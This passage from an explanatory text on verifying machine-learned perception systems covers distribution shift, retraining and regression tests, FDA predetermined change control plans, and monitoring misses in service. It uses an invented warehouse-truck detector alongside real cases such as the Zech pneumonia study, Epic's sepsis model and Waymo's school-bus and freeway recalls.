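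It is not always clear which inputs should count as unfamiliar. Valentin asks about features that occurred separately in training but never together. If the training images show people sitting in bright aisles and people standing in dim ones, a person sitting in a dim aisle is a new combination of familiar features, and the detector may handle it well or badly.

Engineers can also train a detector to recognise when the system has left its operational domain. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. It could use satellite navigation to check the road and a camera to check for fog. If the fog check is itself a learned component, it will also make mistakes, and the car may carry on driving itself in conditions outside its domain. Developers try to train the detector on examples of every way the system can leave the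 domain, then look for a threshold that catches essentially all departures without too many false alarms.

Novelty detectors are hard to test because developers would rather add any unfamiliar object they can photograph to the training images. They can hold some objects back and measure how many the detector flags, but the result applies to future surprises only if those resemble the held-back objects. The National Academies conclude that this assumption "cannot be checked prior to deployment", and they say the same of operational-domain detectors. For operational-domain detectors, they suggest having independent teams choose which departures from the domain to test and collect the data, since one team may think of a condition that another overlooked.

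## Do error rates measured before deployment still hold in service?

The truck's makers can measure the detector's miss rate before release and state a confidence level for it. A year later the weights are the same, but the warehouse may have taller racks, different uniforms and low winter sun through the skylights (the truck and its figures are still invented). The miss rate depends on the mix of inputs as well as the weights, which is why packing tables raised one unit's miss rate from 5.5 to 18 percent. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

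The National Academies distinguish three reasons why error rates measured before deployment may not hold in service. The developers may have too few images from part of the operational domain, such as stop signs in harsh weather. They may have trained on simulated images, which never quite match real ones. Or the mix of scenes may change. Training favours common cases, so the error rate rises when rare ones become common, even if every scene is of a familiar kind.

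### Moving a model between hospitals

*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists among known problems a pneumonia detector that worked poorly on chest X-rays from other sites. John Zech and colleagues measured such a drop in performance in a 2018 study in *PLOS Medicine*. They trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on new patients from those two places and from a third, Indiana University's hospital network.

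The performance measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. The network trained on both institutions reached 0.931 on new patients from those institutions and 0.815 in Indiana. The 95 percent interval for Indiana is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, because only about 1 percent of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

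Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2 percent of NIH's. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for disease, would have an AUC of 0.861 on the combined collection. Zech and colleagues found that a network could recognise the hospital from the image more than 99.9 percent of the time. Some of the pneumonia network's AUC of 0.931 therefore probably came from recognising the hospital, which does not help it detect pneumonia in images from Indiana. A test on images set aside at random from the same two hospitals could not reveal this, because recognising the hospital raises the AUC on those images too.

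A change in the mix of sick and healthy patients matters even for a model that takes no shortcuts. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of pneumonias and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy patients at every hospital. At Mount Sinai's prevalence, 82 percent of its flags would be right, but at Indiana's only 8 percent would be. A doctor who learned to trust its flags at Mount Sinai would be misled by most of them in Indiana.

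The hospital software company Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for the sepsis warning model it had sold to hundreds of American hospitals. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the model against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm threshold they examined, it missed 67 percent of the 2,552 stays with sepsis while raising an alarm in 18 percent of all stays. Part of the gap between the reported and measured AUCs may come from different definitions of sepsis, so distribution shift may not explain all of it.

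Lighting and equipment can also cause a shift. In 2020, Google researchers reported that an eye-disease detector used in clinics in Thailand had rejected 21 percent of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade, partly because nurses often took them in rooms that were not dark enough. Rejecting a photograph is safer than misreading it, but the patient may go home without an answer. For the truck, a comparable change might be a replacement camera with a different sensor.

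The makers can repeat part of their safety test in a new warehouse. By the formula for tests without a miss, 299 independent encounters there would support a 1 percent upper bound on that warehouse's miss rate. They would have to repeat the test at every site and, strictly, in every season.

### One fault in thousands of vehicles

If each truck has one collision in 100 years on average, a fleet of 1,000 trucks averages ten a year. If the collisions are independent, the fleet will have between 7 and 13 in about three years out of four. But the collisions might instead all come from a single condition, such as a new jacket that every customer buys at once. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the jacket appears and all 1,000 trucks hit somebody, and there are no collisions otherwise, the average is still ten a year. Yet the fleet has a 74 percent chance of having no collisions in its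 first 30 years.

Real fleets lie between these extremes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs thousands of cars on the same few software versions. It reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, that five of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, and that seven entered freeway lanes with active construction around San Francisco on 18 May (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Independent failures would rarely cluster like this, so the most likely explanation is that many cars with the same weights met the same closures. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 vehicles in the recall had the defect.

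Waymo's best-documented fleet-wide fault concerns school buses. American traffic law generally requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, but Waymo's cars would stop or slow down and then drive on too early. The dates below come mostly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo also wrote.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
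|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues a release with a new method for predicting what other road users intend |
| Mid-September | The release is in wide use |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo's own monitoring picks up |
| 25 September to 14 November | Twelve traffic citations |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
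| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo decides on a formal recall |

The cars detected the buses correctly. An older feature in their software moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August release, the software sometimes classified a stopped car as impeding the bus, and the older feature then made the car drive on. Neither a test of how often the cars recognise school buses nor a test of the older feature alone could have revealed this.

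The release also came into wide use early in the school year, when buses return to the roads. A rise in violations could therefore have come from the new software, the new mix of traffic, or both. Waymo's engineers attributed it to the software.

### Fast fixes and what they leave behind

When vehicles in a fleet share a fault, one update can address it in all of them. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed but did not stop at a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. All 3,791 affected vehicles had an interim update by the end of that day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The update restricted driving in bad weather and changed the cars' maps. Narrowing the operational domain is usually quicker and easier to check than teaching a system to handle the hazard.

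Waymo's school-bus fix shows the limits of fast repair. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it considered its recent software changes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. By late January the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, and a district spokesman told Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, that violations had continued after the recall.

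In at least one of the later cases, the immediate cause was instead a wrong answer from a remote human assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and asked an assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The NTSB's account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary and also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A safety case that counts remote assistants as a safeguard also needs their error rate.

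In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents happened after the remedy. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

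The freeway fault also returned after Waymo updated its cars in June 2026 and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways after more of them had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. On 19 November it filed two new recalls, one for closed lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

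Engineers often try to remove a failure region from a learned system by improving the software on the examples they have collected. A new road closure, for example, may have different cones, signs or lane markings, so software that handles every recorded case may still fail in part of the region.

### Retraining and regression tests

A retrained detector is a new component, so the old one's failure-free hours do not count towards it without further argument. Engineers usually start with regression testing, running the new version on the old tests and looking for cases that used to pass but now fail. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends evaluating a retrained model under both the earlier conditions and the newly observed ones.

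Suppose the makers run both versions on the same 10,000 images of people.

| | New detector finds the person | New detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector found the person | 9,740 | 60 |
| Old detector missed the person | 110 | 90 |

The miss rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, and the drop is unlikely to be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the 170 images on which they disagree would split about 85 each way, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Instead, the new version found the person in 110 of them, nearly four standard deviations above 85. But it also misses 60 people whom the old version found. If most of those 60 are standing on ladders, the update has made the truck more dangerous in any warehouse where staff use ladders, and the makers will see this only if they look at the 60 images.

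Experience with the old version can carry over when the change is small. The new detector can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share of encounters on which the two disagree

The makers can estimate the last term from unlabelled recordings, since they only have to compare the outputs of the two versions. If they move the same weights to a computer that rounds differently, and the output changes in two encounters out of 100,000, the bound rises by 0.002 percentage points. For the retrained detector, which disagrees on 1.7 percent of the images, the bound is 3.7 percent. That is much weaker than the 1.5 percent the makers measured directly, so they need a new test after retraining.

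They also need a test set of past failures, to check that old mistakes do not return, and a separate set of fresh encounters that played no part in any earlier version. Only the second set can provide an error rate.

A staged release limits the damage from a bad update but also delays its discovery. Waymo's fleet covered about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA. The August release was in wide use for roughly eight weeks and led to 12 citations, or about one per 1.3 million miles. At that rate, if Waymo had first put the release on a twentieth of the fleet, the first citation would have taken about 13 weeks, on average. Waymo's own monitoring could have found the problem sooner, since not every event leads to a citation.

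### Approving changes in advance

A regulator that reviewed every retrained model from scratch would discourage improvements. FDA's answer for medical devices is the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and FDA published final guidance for devices with AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts:

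- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way updates reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then release any change that follows the plan without a new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new submission. FDA therefore approves the update procedure before the new weights exist.

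The FDA has no authority over warehouse trucks, but their makers could adopt a similar plan. It might permit retraining twice a year on new images from the same camera, provided that the upper bound on the miss rate is no higher than before in every listed condition and that each truck keeps the old weights in case the new ones perform poorly. The plan would not cover a switch to a thermal camera.

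Such a plan is only as reliable as its acceptance test. A manufacturer that uses the same hidden test images for every update learns a little about them each time. The images also become outdated, since a test set from 2024 can show only that an update does no harm in warehouses as they were in 2024.

### Miles on the road

Service itself can supply the evidence that testing cannot. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula for tests without a failure, 95 percent confidence requires

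3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20 percent, a fleet would need to record nearly 100 deaths, which at the human rate means about 8.8 billion miles.

Fleets have since outgrown that example. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and at two million a week it would reach 275 million in early 2027. However, 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A fair comparison must count this death, even though the Waymo was stopped, because the human rate includes deaths like it. A test planned to allow for one death needs about 435 million miles.

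Because deaths are so rare, researchers compare more common kinds of crash. In a peer-reviewed paper in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025, with crash rates for human drivers in the same places, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. They took the driverless crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

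Over the same distance, the cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers (95 percent interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed (76 to 98 percent). Across all crash types, they had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent. Human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, which is too few to draw any conclusion about deaths.

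The obvious criticism of the study is that the company's own staff wrote it and the company supplied the mileage. The human injury rate is also open to question, because NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police, and researchers raise the rate to allow for this. If that adjustment turned an observed reduction of 71 percent into one of 80 percent, it would change the size of the reduction but not the conclusion that the cars have fewer injury crashes. Insurance claims avoid the underreporting problem. In a 2024 comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the cars had two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. Based on such a small count alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from 72 to 99 percent.

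The miles also belong to many software versions, which is a more serious problem for a safety case. No single version drove all 56.7 million, and the school-bus fault appeared in a release that came out half a year after the study period ended. Pooling the miles assumes that each release is about as safe as the last. That is a reasonable guess if the company has a good testing process, but it is a claim about the company and that process.

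Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so a fleet could regularly pass stopped buses and still have an excellent crash record. In the recall statement printed by The Robot Report, the company's chief safety officer cited twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. That rate is compatible with the fault because it is an average over millions of ordinary miles, which include very few children stepping off a bus.

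Conversely, a crash can enter the statistics even though the perception worked. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that its model estimates an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car's behavior, including its speed, was appropriate for a school zone at drop-off time, which the detector's miss rate does not measure.

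### Misses that leave no record

The truck's makers will also want to know whether the detector's miss rate is changing in service. False alarms are easy to count because each one stops the truck. A miss leaves no detection box in the log, and usually nothing happens because most people step aside. The log therefore looks much the same whether the truck misses many people or meets few.

The truck's software can monitor its inputs without labels by tracking image brightness, the number of boxes per hour and the distribution of scores, and raise an alarm when they drift. But the detector's output gives a distorted picture of the mix of workers, because it leaves out those the detector misses. The hand-worked unit, for example, misses 2.3 percent of upright workers and 34.5 percent of bending ones. When the share of bending workers rises from 10 to 50 percent, their share of detections rises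 from 7 to 40 percent, which is large enough to notice. If instead a tenth of the workers start wearing dark coats that the unit misses 98 percent of the time, they will make up only about 0.2 percent of its detections, and the log will hardly change.

Finding such people requires another source of information. Sometimes later images are enough. If the truck first detects a worker when she is a metre away, engineers can replay the recording and count the earlier images that show her. Disagreement between two sources can also reveal missed people. The National Academies' 2023 report mentions driverless-car developers who selectively record data when the software and a human driver would act differently. On the truck, the laser scanner could trigger a recording whenever it finds an object in the path where the camera has reported nobody, and staff could then check whether the object was a person.

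Two sources even allow an estimate of the people whom both missed. Suppose that in one week the camera finds 980 people and the scanner 900, and that 890 appear in both lists. The scanner has then found 890 of the camera's 980. If it finds the same share of everybody, the total is

980 × 900 / 890 ≈ 991

so the camera missed 11 people, ten of whom the scanner caught. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. It assumes that the two sources miss people independently, so the true number is higher if some people, such as the worker leaning out from a rack, are hard for both.

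Finally, the makers can pay people to label a random sample of recordings. With 300 encounters a week and a miss rate of 2 percent, they expect six misses. If they investigate whenever there are 11 or more, they will investigate needlessly about twice a year, and they will notice a doubling of the miss rate within the first week about two times in three. For a detector that misses one person in 1,000, the same sample would contain a miss about once every three weeks, and a doubling could go unnoticed for months. To detect a doubling as quickly as before, they would have to label 6,000 encounters a week.

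Outsiders can sometimes observe failures better than the operator can. Cameras on the buses recorded the Austin violations, and the school district reported them to the police. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 after a single reported incident in Georgia, but it considered earlier incidents highly likely given how many miles the fleet had driven. Waymo's later chronology begins with the first event the company knew about, on 22 September. Most warehouses have security cameras, so the truck's makers could ask for the recordings.
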